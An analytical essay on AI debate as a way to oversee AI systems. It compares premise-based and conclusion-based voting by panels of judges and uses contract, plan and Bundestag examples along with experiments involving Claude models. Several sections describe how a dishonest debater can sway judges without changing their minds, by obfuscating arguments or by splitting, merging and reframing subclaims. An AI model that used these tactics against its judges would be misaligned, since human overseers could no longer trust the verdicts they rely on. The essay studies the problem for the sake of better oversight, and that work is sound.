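Training experiments suggest that the opponent may be better placed to exploit a weak judge. When Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with a judge that couldn't solve the problems itself, the critic swayed it easily. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the stronger judge had reached without a reply. The critic corresponds to the opponent here, and "this solution is correct" is a conjunctive claim, since every step must hold. If weak judges generally believe objections too readily,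 the premise-based rule offers some protection, because the opponent must persuade a majority to reject the same step.

That protection depends on how the steps are divided. If the opponent can combine two unrelated doubts in one subclaim, judges who disagree about what is wrong will all vote against it, just as they would vote against the whole claim under the conclusion-based rule.

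## Who writes the list of subclaims

Under the premise-based rule, the verdict depends on the list of subclaims as well as on the judges' opinions. In court, the law supplies most of that list. In many versions of AI debate, one debater writes the list and the other chooses which item the judges will rule on. A debater may therefore be able to win by changing the list, even if they can't change any judge's opinion.

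### One path through the argument

A recursive debate over a conjunctive claim goes as follows:

1. The proponent splits the root claim into subclaims and asserts that all of them are true.
2. The opponent picks one subclaim to contest.
3. The proponent splits that subclaim into smaller ones, and the opponent picks again.
4. Once the contested claim is simple enough, the judges rule on it. Whoever wins that ruling wins the whole debate.

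*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a shared library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that it doesn't match the version in use, so the judge only has to check the version.

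In the debates Irving and colleagues propose, a debater needs to refute only one of the other side's points to defeat the whole argument, even if that side made several. Otherwise a short debate couldn't stand in for a large tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find this rule unintuitive. If a debater makes one moving point and one weak point, and the other side shows that the weak one is misleading, a judge may still be tempted to believe the moving one.

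### A premise-based verdict from a single vote

Suppose a panel makes the final ruling by majority. In the contract case, two of the three judges thought the contract was valid and two thought the defendant breached it, but only one thought both. The plaintiff claims damages and splits the claim into two subclaims, validity and breach. The defendant contests one of them, and the panel votes only on that one. Whichever it is, the panel rules 2–1 for the plaintiff, who wins damages that two of the three judges would refuse. The record contains only that vote, so nobody could discover the paradox from it afterwards.

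For any conjunctive claim, an opponent that contests the subclaim with the least support produces the premise-based verdict. If some subclaim lacks a majority, the opponent contests it and wins. If every subclaim has a majority, the opponent loses whichever one it contests.

When a claim contains an "or", the proponent chooses which alternative to defend. In the earlier example, a plan merits approval if it would work and is either affordable or eligible for a grant. The opponent chooses which of the two conditions to contest. If it contests the second, the proponent chooses whether to argue that the plan is affordable or that it is eligible for a grant. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use this kind of descent through subclaims to show how little a judge needs to inspect. Their proof concerns a single verifier and facts with fixed answers,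 but the same reasoning works if a panel's majority supplies each answer. If both sides play optimally, the debate ends in the premise-based verdict, however many levels it has.

They also analyse a version in which one debater writes out the result of every step and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For an input of a million bits, they estimate that the judge must read about 20.

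This saves the judges a lot of time, but it can also cause the two voting rules to produce very different results. Suppose an argument has a thousand steps and 99% of judges accept each one. A panel would almost certainly uphold any step the opponent contested, so the argument would win. But if judges' doubts about different steps are independent, only about one judge in 23,000 would accept all thousand steps.

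The theory of recursive debate omits this gap because it usually treats human judgment as a function that gives one yes-or-no answer to each question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still uses that model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines the right answer to the root claim as whatever a fixed procedure derives from the human answers. If those answers are a panel's majority votes on the subclaims, the premise-based verdict is correct by definition. The paper's theorems then show that the debater defending this verdict can win, but not that this verdict is better than the one the judges would have reached on the whole claim.

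### When the opponent picks the wrong subclaim

Debate matches the premise-based rule only if the opponent knows which subclaim would lose the vote. In the previous section's example, all five judges opposed the plan, but a majority rejected only the subclaim that it is affordable. An opponent who contests affordability wins, but if the opponent contests fairness instead, they lose 2–3 and the plan passes, even though every judge opposes it and the premise-based rule would reject it.

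With a conjunctive claim, the opponent's mistakes can only help the proponent. The table shows how much they help, using the invented panel of nine independent judges from the previous section. It compares an opponent who always finds a losing subclaim, if there is one, with an opponent who picks a subclaim at random.

| Chance that the plan passes | Perfect picks (same as premise-based rule) | Random picks |
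|---|---|---|
| Bad plan, each judge has a 50% chance of accepting each subclaim | 12.5% | 50% |
| Bad plan, 50% for one subclaim and 80% for the others | 48% | 82% |
| Good plan, 80% for each subclaim | 94% | 98% |

A dishonest proponent can write a list of subclaims in which the opponent can't find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a number that is the product of two very large primes. The proponent claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so both know that one of the assertions is false. But to find out which one, they would have to find a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The opponent has to guess, and if there are ten ranges,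 guesses wrong nine times in ten.

In their solution, prover-estimator debate, the proponent, called the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each assertion a 10% chance of being false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably pick an assertion whose probability is far off, and it earns little because its reward depends on the size of the error. A human judges only the final subclaim, in the last round.

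The prover now controls both the list and the choice of subclaim, but the estimator can defeat even a correct argument by slightly doubting many of its subclaims. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the larger claim changes with probability at most ρε. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

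For a conjunctive claim whose subclaims are all true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, since an error in any of them changes the result. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover shrinks as ρ grows, so a prover has some reason to keep the list short. When a panel votes by majority on each subclaim, the proponent instead has an incentive to make the list longer.

### Evidence that has to be added up

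Following one path also works only if one subclaim can settle the matter, which Irving and colleagues doubted from the start. Many judgments require weighing several lines of evidence, but a debate explores only one. They suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, as in counting primes, but they say it is unclear whether it works in general. For arguments built from several weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater overstated that confidence.

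Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol in the 2023 paper, applies a similar idea. One debater carries out a task and writes down every step, and the other may stop the task at one step. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn and tells the first debater to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The debater excludes one and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If the other debater objects, human raters judge only that study. The first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

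The panel's vote share settles the dispute, not its majority. In the model, each human answer is a random draw, so a claim that two thirds of raters accept counts as true two times in three. If the contract case worked this way, with a fresh draw for each question, damages would follow with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The premise-based rule instead rounds each two-thirds share up to a "yes" before combining them, while the conclusion-based rule rounds the one-third share who accept both down to a "no". Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee a correct verdict only if the probability is above two thirds or below one third, so their guarantee does not cover a result of 4/9.

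Their protocol also needs more human answers when small changes in opinion have a large effect on the result, as they do in long conjunctive claims. If support for each of ten subclaims falls from 100% to 95%, the chance of ten independent "yes" answers falls to about 60%. A small panel can't measure vote shares that precisely. If three quarters of all raters would agree with a subclaim, the share on a panel of nine typically differs from 75% by about 14 percentage points.

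### Splitting and merging

When judges vote yes or no, the proponent of a conjunctive claim can rescue a subclaim that the panel rejects by splitting it. Suppose the plan is affordable if and only if the city can pay to build it and can pay to run it, with a separate budget for each. Five judges hold these opinions:

| | Can the city pay to build it? | Can the city pay to run it? | Is it affordable? |
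|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judges B and C | yes | no | no |
| Judges D and E | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 | no, 1–4 |

The plan fails if the list contains "it is affordable", but if the list contains that subclaim's two parts instead, both parts pass. The split repeats the doctrinal paradox one level down, with "it is affordable" as the conclusion and its parts as the premises. By splitting a subclaim into three parts, the proponent can get every part passed even when the whole panel rejects the subclaim.

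Splitting works only if the judges who object disagree about what is wrong. If three of the five think the running costs are too high, they will still outvote the others on that subclaim, though the proponent could then try splitting it further.

Under the premise-based rule, splitting a conjunctive subclaim can never hurt the proponent, provided judges accept that the parts add up to the whole, because anyone who accepts the whole then accepts every part. For the same reason, merging subclaims can never hurt the opponent. In the previous section's second panel of five, four judges thought the plan was fair and four thought it was affordable, but only three thought it was both. The opponent had to change two judges' minds when the panel voted on the two subclaims separately, but would need to change only one if the list merged them into "it is fair and affordable".

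Merging all the subclaims into one leaves judges voting only on the root claim, which is the conclusion-based rule. The two rules therefore differ only in how far the subclaims are merged. The table shows the effect of merging for nine independent judges. Each judge has an 80% chance of accepting each of the good plan's three subclaims and a 50% chance of accepting each of the bad plan's.

| How the judges vote | Good plan passes | Bad plan passes |
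|---|---|---|
| On each subclaim separately | 94% | 12.5% |
| On "it would work" and on "it is fair and affordable" | 80% | 2.4% |
| On all three as one claim | 53% | 0.25% |

Splitting the subclaims further makes approval even more likely. Suppose each of the nine judges has a 50% chance of accepting "it is affordable", so the panel is equally likely to pass or reject it. If the proponent splits it into two parts, each judge accepts each part about 71% of the time, and all these opinions are independent, the panel has an 83% chance of passing both parts. With three parts that each judge accepts about 79% of the time, the chance of passing all three is 93%. Each judge still has a 50% chance of accepting all the parts. By comparison, the measured effect of rhetoric in the previous section raised the chance of a majority for an evenly balanced subclaim from 50% to 70%.

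When a claim is disjunctive, meaning that any one of its grounds is enough to establish it, the opponent benefits if judges vote on each ground separately, and the proponent benefits if the grounds are merged into one subclaim. In *Tidewater*, neither of the two grounds for upholding the act had a majority, but five of the nine justices accepted one or the other. If the Court had voted on whether at least one of the grounds allowed Congress to open the federal courts to District residents, that subclaim would have passed 5–4.

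### Equivalent lists

A debater can also change the verdict without changing the length of the list. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, base their example on a 1991 debate in the German parliament about moving from Bonn to Berlin. They imagine a committee of three that must decide whether to move both the parliament and the government. For simplicity, each institution must be in one city or the other.

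| | Move the parliament? | Move the government? | Have both in the same city? | Move both to Berlin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 1–2 | no, 1–2 |

If the committee votes on moving the parliament and moving the government, both subclaims pass and both institutions move. If it votes on moving the parliament and keeping the two institutions in the same city, the second subclaim fails and they don't both move. Each list is logically equivalent to the root claim, because moving the parliament and keeping the two together means moving both. Under the conclusion-based rule, the answer is no with either list.

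Cariani and his co-authors looked for rules that always give complete, consistent verdicts and don't depend on which of several equivalent lists is used. If there are enough basic claims (three for a panel of three, four for a panel of nine), such a rule must group the judges who agree on everything and adopt one group's opinions, such as those of the largest group. But when no two judges fully agree, as on this committee, the rule has to break a tie, so it can't treat all judges equally. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, judges can also sometimes gain by lying. A designer who wants complete verdicts must therefore accept a dictator, a rule that judges can manipulate, or a rule that depends on the list.

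This matters less if one list is clearly the right one. In some cases, the reasons for and against each subclaim have no bearing on the others, a condition that Cariani and colleagues take from Nehring. The plan's three subclaims come fairly close, since whether the plan would work has little bearing on whether it is fair. The Berlin lists don't, because a member who wants the institutions together can't decide where one should go without considering the other. Cariani and colleagues see no general reason to think that every question has a natural list. When a question has none, a dispute over the list can become a dispute over the verdict.

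Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, shows how someone who controls the ballot can exploit this. A majority of a central bank's board believes that prices won't rise, but the chair wants the board to find that they will. The chair takes that question off the ballot and replaces it with two others:

| | Will the economy grow? | If it grows, will prices rise? | Will prices rise? |
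|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | no | yes | no |
| Member C | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 1–2 |

The board is now committed to the view that prices will rise, although none of its members has changed their mind. In AI debate, the debater who writes the list of subclaims has the same power as the chair.

Dietrich then looks for rules that would prevent such reversals. He requires a rule to satisfy independence, always give complete and consistent verdicts, and make the panel accept anything that follows from every judge's opinions, even if it isn't on the ballot. With three or more judges, only a dictatorship meets these requirements, unless the ballot has at most two claims or its claims can be ordered so that each implies the next, as "prices will rise by at most 2%" implies "prices will rise by at most 3%". The plan's three subclaims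 fit neither exception. The earlier dictatorship theorems applied only to much more tightly connected claims.

### Different judges for different subclaims

Designers could give each subclaim to judges who know about it, such as accountants for affordability. No judge would then have to consider the whole claim, so the panel would have to use the premise-based rule.

Dividing a fixed number of judges among the subclaims makes each panel smaller. If nine judges split into three panels of three, and each judge has an 80% chance of accepting a subclaim of the good plan, the plan passes 72% of the time. If all nine vote on every subclaim, it passes 94% of the time. Specialists would each need about a 92% chance of accepting a true subclaim to make up the difference. The opponent also has an easier task, because two judges on any one panel can defeat the plan. And it isn't obvious who the specialists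 on fairness would be.

Recursive debate avoids the problem of small panels because only one subclaim reaches the judges. The designers can wait until the opponent has picked it and then seat nine specialists in its subject. But the opponent's choice then determines who the judges are, so a dishonest opponent could pick a subclaim because its specialists are easy to mislead.

### When judges dispute the connection rule

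All of this assumes that judges agree on how the subclaims settle the root claim, which they may not do on questions of value. A judge can think that the plan would probably work, is barely fair and is barely affordable, and still decide that it has too little to recommend it to be worth approving. For example, the judge might score each quality out of ten and require at least 5 on each and at least 18 in total. A plan that scores 6, 5 and 5 passes on every subclaim but fails overall.

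If three judges all reason this way, they vote 3–0 for each subclaim and 0–3 on approval. The judges agree on everything, but the two rules still conflict because a "yes" on a subclaim doesn't record how narrowly the plan passed. In a recursive debate, the opponent loses whichever of the three subclaims it challenges, even though every judge would vote against approval.

A flawed split causes the same problem on factual questions. When we split "it is affordable" earlier, we assumed that the city had separate budgets for building and running costs. If both come from one budget, the city may be able to pay for either but not both. Every judge could then accept both parts and still think the plan unaffordable.

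The opponent therefore needs a way to contest the connection rule. One option is to add a fourth subclaim, such as "nothing else counts against approval". Judges who find the plan too weak overall can vote against this subclaim, and the root claim is again the conjunction of its subclaims. But the new subclaim merges all remaining objections into one, which helps the opponent as any other merger would. If the proponent may split it, the judges are again voting on a list that a debater wrote.

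Voting on the connection rule doesn't guarantee a verdict that most judges accept. On Dietrich's board, "If the economy grows, prices will rise" passed 2–1, but one of its two supporters didn't expect growth.

The designers could also treat the subclaims as necessary but not sufficient. A "no" on any subclaim would reject the plan, while a "yes" on all three would send it to a further vote on approval. But if the judges are consistent, any plan that wins the approval vote would already have passed on every subclaim, so the final verdict always matches the conclusion-based rule's. The votes on the subclaims may still show why a plan failed.

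### Choosing the root claim

Under the conclusion-based rule, splitting, merging or reframing subclaims does not change how the panel counts its votes. Judges can apply different connection rules, and they can vote no because of an objection that neither debater listed. But the list can still influence their opinions. A long list of points in the plan's favour may impress judges even if they vote only once, and a list that omits the running costs may lead them to forget those costs.

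The rule also gives no protection against the choice of the root claim. In the original debate game, each debater proposes its own answer to a question, so on an open question the debater writes the claim that the panel will vote on. Suppose a panel is considering what a town should build, and three judges value the proposals as follows, where a positive number means that the benefits outweigh the costs:

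| | School | Road | School and road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Judge B | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Judge C | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Votes to build | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–1 |

The panel would reject either project alone but approve both together, so a debater who wants the road can get it approved by answering "build a school and a road". The other debater can point out the bundling, but A and B would sincerely vote for the package even if they understood the tactic.

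The conclusion-based rule also requires judges who can assess the whole claim. In the software example, the judge checks the version of a library and never reads the rest of the code. If a panel voted on whether the whole change was correct, its members would be voting mostly on code that none of them had read. When a claim is too large for judges to assess whole, they can rule only on its parts, and the verdict depends on how someone else divided it.

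## Which rule is right more often

A rule that is hard to exploit is of little use if it often gives the wrong verdict after an honest debate. When nobody misleads the judges and they make only ordinary mistakes, the premise-based rule is better at accepting true conjunctive claims and the conclusion-based rule is better at rejecting false ones. Which rule is more accurate overall depends on how often the claims are true, the number of judges and which way they tend to err.

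### Nine judges and a contract

Suppose nine judges hear the contract case, in which damages require both a valid contract and a breach. Each judge has a 70% chance of being right about each subclaim, and all their errors are independent. Bovens and Rabinowicz give formulas for such panels in *Democracy and Argument*. The figures below come from applying those formulas to nine judges, not from experiments.

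The formulas build on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If independent judges are each more likely to be right than wrong about a claim, their majority is more accurate than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time.

If both subclaims are true, the premise-based rule needs both majorities to be right, which happens 81.2% of the time. Under the conclusion-based rule, a judge votes for damages only if they get both subclaims right, which has a 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, chance of happening. Because each judge is slightly more likely to vote wrong than right, the panel awards damages 47.5% of the time, slightly less often than a single judge would.

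Suppose the contract was valid but the defendant did not breach it. The premise-based rule goes wrong only if the majority is right about the contract and wrong about the breach, so it is right 91.1% of the time. Under the conclusion-based rule, only 21% of judges find both a valid contract and a breach, and so vote for damages. It is rare for at least five of the nine to vote this way, so the panel is right 97.6% of the time.

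The gap between the rules narrows as the judges improve:

| Each judge's accuracy on a subclaim | Both true: premise-based | Both true: conclusion-based | One false: premise-based | One false: conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53.8% | 18.9% | 80.4% | 95.8% |
| 70% | 81.2% | 47.5% | 91.1% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 96.1% | 81.1% | 98.1% | 99.3% |

Adding subclaims widens the gap in accuracy between the two rules when the whole claim is true. If the plan from earlier sections deserves approval on all three counts, nine judges who are each 70% accurate on each count approve it 73% of the time under the premise-based rule and 16% under the conclusion-based rule. If the plan fails on one count, the judges correctly reject it 92% of the time under the premise-based rule and 99.5% under the conclusion-based rule.

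The advantages are reversed for a disjunctive claim. List shows that the premise-based rule does at least as well as the conclusion-based rule when every ground is false, and no better when at least one ground is true.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A judge can correctly reject a false claim for the wrong reasons. In the case without a breach, 79% of judges vote against damages, but only 49% of all judges are right about both subclaims. Another 21% correctly see that there was no breach but wrongly think the contract was invalid. The remaining 9% are wrong about both subclaims, believing that the contract was invalid and that the defendant broke it.

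Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculate how often each rule is right for the right reasons. The premise-based rule meets this standard when a majority is right about each subclaim, and the conclusion-based rule meets it when a majority of judges are each right about both. On the panel of nine, the figures are 81.2% for the premise-based rule and 47.5% for the conclusion-based rule, whichever subclaims are true. The premise-based rule always does at least as well on this measure, because whenever a majority of judges are each right about both subclaims, a majority is right about each one.

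When there is no breach, about 50 percentage points of the conclusion-based rule's 97.6% therefore come from cases where fewer than five judges had the facts right. For the premise-based rule, the figure is about 10 points.

How much it matters that a correct verdict rests on wrong reasons depends on whether those reasons are used again. If the vote only decides whether to approve a plan, a correct rejection is just as useful when the judges are confused. But if later debates rely on the panel's findings on the subclaims, a wrong finding can do damage even when the first verdict was correct. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that philosophers also disagree about whether a true belief must rest on good reasons to count as knowledge. Some require only a reliable method, and the conclusion-based rule is sometimes the more reliable one.

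### How often the claims are true

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of true and false claims. Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that each subclaim has the same chance of being true, independently of the other. If that chance is 50%, the panel of nine is right 90.6% of the time under the premise-based rule and 85.7% under the conclusion-based rule. The conclusion-based rule is more accurate only when the chance is below about 31%, so that fewer than one in ten claims for damages is justified.

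*Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006) gives the full analysis and finds the same pattern more generally. The premise-based rule is usually more accurate, but the conclusion-based rule can do better when the panel is small, the judges are weak and most claims are false. High accuracy is easy to reach when most claims are false, though. If each subclaim is true only 10% of the time, the conclusion-based rule is right about 99% of the time, but so is a rule that rejects every claim without a vote.

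When each subclaim is as likely to be true as false, the two rules disagree in about 12% of cases on this panel. In those cases, the premise-based verdict is correct 71% of the time, about 2.4 times as often as the conclusion-based verdict. If wrongly awarding damages is more than 2.4 times as bad as wrongly refusing them, the conclusion-based rule does less harm on average, even though it is less accurate.

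On a panel of three, the two rules are almost equally accurate. If the judges are again 70% accurate and the chances again even, the premise-based rule is right 80.7% of the time and the conclusion-based rule 80.9%. Panels of AI judges may be closer to this case than their size suggests, since the nine language models mentioned earlier provided about as much information as two or two and a half independent voters. Three independent judges only roughly approximate nine similar models, but designers of such panels may have little reason to prefer either rule for its accuracy.

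Larger panels of independent judges favour the premise-based rule. List shows that its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows if each judge is better than chance on every subclaim. When a claim requires two subclaims and both are true, the conclusion-based rule approaches 100% only if judges exceed List's threshold of about 71% accuracy on each. Below that threshold, it almost always fails on large enough panels. If judges are 70% accurate on each subclaim, the conclusion-based rule correctly awards damages 47.5% of the time with nine judges, 42% with 101 and 26% with 1,001. When at least one subclaim is false, both rules approach 100%, but the conclusion-based rule does so faster.

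### Judges who err in one direction

These calculations assume that judges recognise true and false subclaims equally well, but real judges may be too lenient or too sceptical. The table extends Bovens and Rabinowicz's model to judges who lean towards accepting or rejecting subclaims. All three panels have nine independent judges who are right 70% of the time on average, and each of the two subclaims is as likely to be true as false.

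| Judges | Accept a true subclaim | Accept a false subclaim | Premise-based rule is right | Conclusion-based rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 70% | 30% | 91% | 86% |
| Lenient | 80% | 40% | 84% | 89% |
| Sceptical | 60% | 20% | 88% | 80% |

The conclusion-based rule is more accurate with lenient judges, because its strictness makes up for their leniency. With sceptical judges, the same strictness adds to their bias. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a weak judge believed the critic's objections too readily, which is a form of scepticism. A panel of such judges would probably be more accurate under the premise-based rule, while judges who favour whatever sounds plausible would probably be more accurate under the conclusion-based rule. A designer could estimate judges' bias by testing them on subclaims with known answers, and knowing the bias may be more useful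 than knowing their average accuracy.

### Judges who all want the right answer

Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that judges vote according to their beliefs. As discussed earlier, judges who want the panel to agree with them have a reason to lie under the premise-based rule. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, consider judges who all want the correct verdict and agree on the connection rule and on how bad each kind of error is. These judges differ only because each has separate, imperfect evidence.

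Such judges may have a reason to misreport even under the conclusion-based rule. Suppose one of the nine judges in the contract case thinks the contract was valid but doubts the breach. Her vote matters only if the other eight split 4–4. If they vote honestly, a 4–4 split is much more likely when the defendant owes damages, because each judge then has a 49% chance of voting yes, compared with 21% or less otherwise. If the four combinations of true and false subclaims were initially equally likely, she should think it about 65% likely, given a split, that damages are owed. If she wants the right verdict, she should therefore vote yes, against her own opinion.

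De Clippel and Eliaz look for equilibria, sets of strategies in which no judge can gain by changing strategy alone. They prove that the premise-based rule can reproduce the verdicts of any equilibrium under the conclusion-based rule. For a conjunctive claim, each judge who would have voted yes on damages now votes yes on every subclaim, and each judge who would have voted no now votes no on every subclaim. The panel then reaches the same verdict as before. No judge gains by voting yes on some subclaims and no on others, because such a ballot always produces the same verdict as one of the two uniform ballots.

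The best equilibrium under the premise-based rule is therefore at least as good as the best under the conclusion-based rule, and in at least one example it is strictly better. The result covers any connection rule that allows both verdicts, any finite panel, and any majority requirement short of unanimity. It also holds when some kinds of evidence are more reliable than others. But it requires each judge's evidence to be independent of the others' once the facts are fixed, and copies of one model reading the same transcript are unlikely to meet that condition.

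In large panels, the advantage nearly always shrinks to almost nothing. List's result that the conclusion-based rule can fail on large panels assumes honest judges, who vote for damages only if they accept both subclaims. Suppose instead that judges are 70% accurate on each subclaim, and that those who accept only one still vote for damages one time in five. About 57% of all judges then vote yes when damages are owed, and at most 33% when they aren't, so a large panel is almost always right.

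The 2015 published version of De Clippel and Eliaz's paper reaches the same main conclusion for finite panels. This conclusion supports the premise-based rule less strongly than it may appear to. Judges may not find the equilibrium even though it exists, and AI judges would have to reason about how the rest of the panel votes. The proof also relies on the same uniform ballots that outcome-oriented judges cast, so a reader may learn nothing from the record about what the judges believe. If a designer tells judges to report their honest opinions and they comply, Bovens and Rabinowicz's calculations are the better guide.

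### When there may be no right answer

All these comparisons assume that the root claim is true or false regardless of how anyone votes. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, notes that some people doubt whether political questions have correct answers. On one view, the right decision is just the one a legitimate procedure produces. Bovens and Rabinowicz reply that people who lose a vote often accept the procedure but still think the decision was wrong, and they may appeal to the group's shared goals instead of their own interests. If that complaint can be justified, it makes sense to ask which rule is more accurate.

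If the verdict can't be checked against a known answer, the designer has to choose another standard, and that choice can settle which rule counts as right without providing any evidence that it is more accurate. If the right verdict is defined as the one most judges would support after considering everything, the conclusion-based rule is right by definition. If it is defined as the one that follows from the panel's shared view of each consideration, the premise-based rule is right by definition.

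Mixed claims are easier to handle. People can later check whether the plan works and whether it is affordable, even if they can't check whether it is fair. Separate votes let a designer measure the judges' accuracy on the first two questions and treat the third as a decision about values. A single vote on approval combines all three, so when a plan turns out badly, nobody can tell whether the judges made a bad forecast or had different priorities. Bovens and Rabinowicz also mention Pettit's argument that announcing the premises lets citizens challenge a decision by disputing its reasons, which is valuable even if there is no correct answer.

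Experiments on debate mostly avoid subjective questions. Carro and colleagues left them out because a debate that changes people's minds on one hasn't necessarily improved their judgment. They plan a separate study with other measures, such as bias and fairness.

### Panels of people and models

The experiment by Carro and colleagues shows how panels perform on questions with known answers. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments, including supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three short turns. Judges chose a statement before the debate and, in most conditions, chose between the same two again afterwards.

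The 507 human judgments came from five conditions. Among the 92 people who read a debate and judged it alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in a consultancy condition, accuracy showed no statistically significant change (from 51.3% to 48.8%), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The researchers simulated panel votes using 216 people who had each judged a debate individually. They put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. By simple majority, the 72 groups would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant. But weighting by confidence produced the correct verdict in only two more groups after the debate, 47 instead of 45, so it may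 not be better than a simple majority.

These increases were measured in the same groups before and after a debate, and most of the improvement came from the debate. Across the three conditions that supplied the groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% the researchers found. The comparison is approximate because the groups used only two thirds of those individuals, but it suggests that a panel of three adds only a few points.

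Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, people who had read the debate discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Voting helped AI judges even less. On the panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies described earlier, neither simple nor weighted voting significantly raised accuracy, and the votes largely matched the beliefs the researchers had assigned. After the debate, simple majority votes on panels of three were right 95.5% of the time when two judges started with the true belief and 12.1% when two started with the false one. Weighting votes by confidence is risky with such judges because they were more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, whether or not it was true.

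When the copies discussed the case, they tended to conform. On panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Some of that fall occurred because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong.

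Judges gave up correct minority views more often (25.8%) than they corrected false ones (17.7%). The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that false views are more persuasive. On panels of seven that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers can't tell whether the models or the personas made the difference, and they did not test voting without discussion on mixed panels.

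### What a direct comparison would need

Every panel in that experiment voted only on whole statements, and earlier experiments used single judges, so they had no votes to combine. None of these experiments can show which of the two rules is more accurate in an AI debate, and the case for either still rests on calculations.

Their data raise a doubt about one assumption behind those calculations, that each judge answers connected questions consistently. Before the debate, each person gave an opinion on the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then chose between two specific statements. The researchers wrote the true statement to fit the true general belief and the false statement to fit the false one. Yet about 30% of people with the false general belief chose the true specific statement. Reading the statements may have changed some people's minds, and others may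 have been guessing. But if judges do answer connected questions inconsistently, even a single judge's votes on the subclaims may not match the verdict that judge would give on the whole claim.

Studies that compare rubric scores with a single overall score can show whether smaller questions make a judge more accurate. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge scores one at a time, and a formula then combines the scores. If only one judge scores each answer, though, the comparison doesn't show what happens when judges object to different items. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with numbered steps, which lowered peak accuracy, has the same limitation.

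Such a loss could outweigh the premise-based rule's advantage. In the contract case with nine judges and even chances, the two rules are equally accurate overall if judges are right 70% of the time when they weigh the subclaims privately and 66% when they vote on them separately.

Researchers could compare the rules directly by showing the same debates to two randomly chosen sets of judges and asking one set about each subclaim and the other only about the root claim. Using the same judges for both votes would show how often the rules give different verdicts from the same opinions, but voting on the subclaims first might change how the judges vote on the root claim. The debates would need known answers for the subclaims as well as the root claim. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't distinguish panels that were right for good reasons from panels whose mistakes happened to lead to the correct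 verdict.

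## What a panel can do when the votes disagree

Nobody has compared voting on subclaims with voting on the whole claim in an AI debate, so a designer may prefer not to choose between them. A panel could take both votes, require larger majorities, settle the claims one at a time or look for a compromise verdict, and some judges have chosen a method case by case. None of these removes the need to choose, and several give a losing debater a new reason to keep the panel divided. The percentages below are calculated for hypothetical panels of independent judges, except those from a named experiment.

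### Taking both votes

Suppose the judges vote on each subclaim and also on the root claim, and the panel approves the plan only if it passes under both the premise-based and the conclusion-based rule. For a conjunctive claim, this is equivalent to using the conclusion-based rule alone, because by the earlier proof, a plan that wins the vote on the root claim also passes under the premise-based rule. If the panel instead approves a plan that passes under either rule, this is equivalent to using the premise-based rule alone. For a disjunctive claim, the two results swap.

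The second vote therefore adds only a warning. If every subclaim passes and the root claim fails, the panel knows that its verdict depends on which vote it follows. If the panel approves the plan but rejects the subclaim that it is fair, some judges have been inconsistent or don't accept the connection rule. The safeguard for unanimous panels that Dietrich and Mongin examined applies only in the most extreme case, when every judge rejects a plan whose subclaims all pass.

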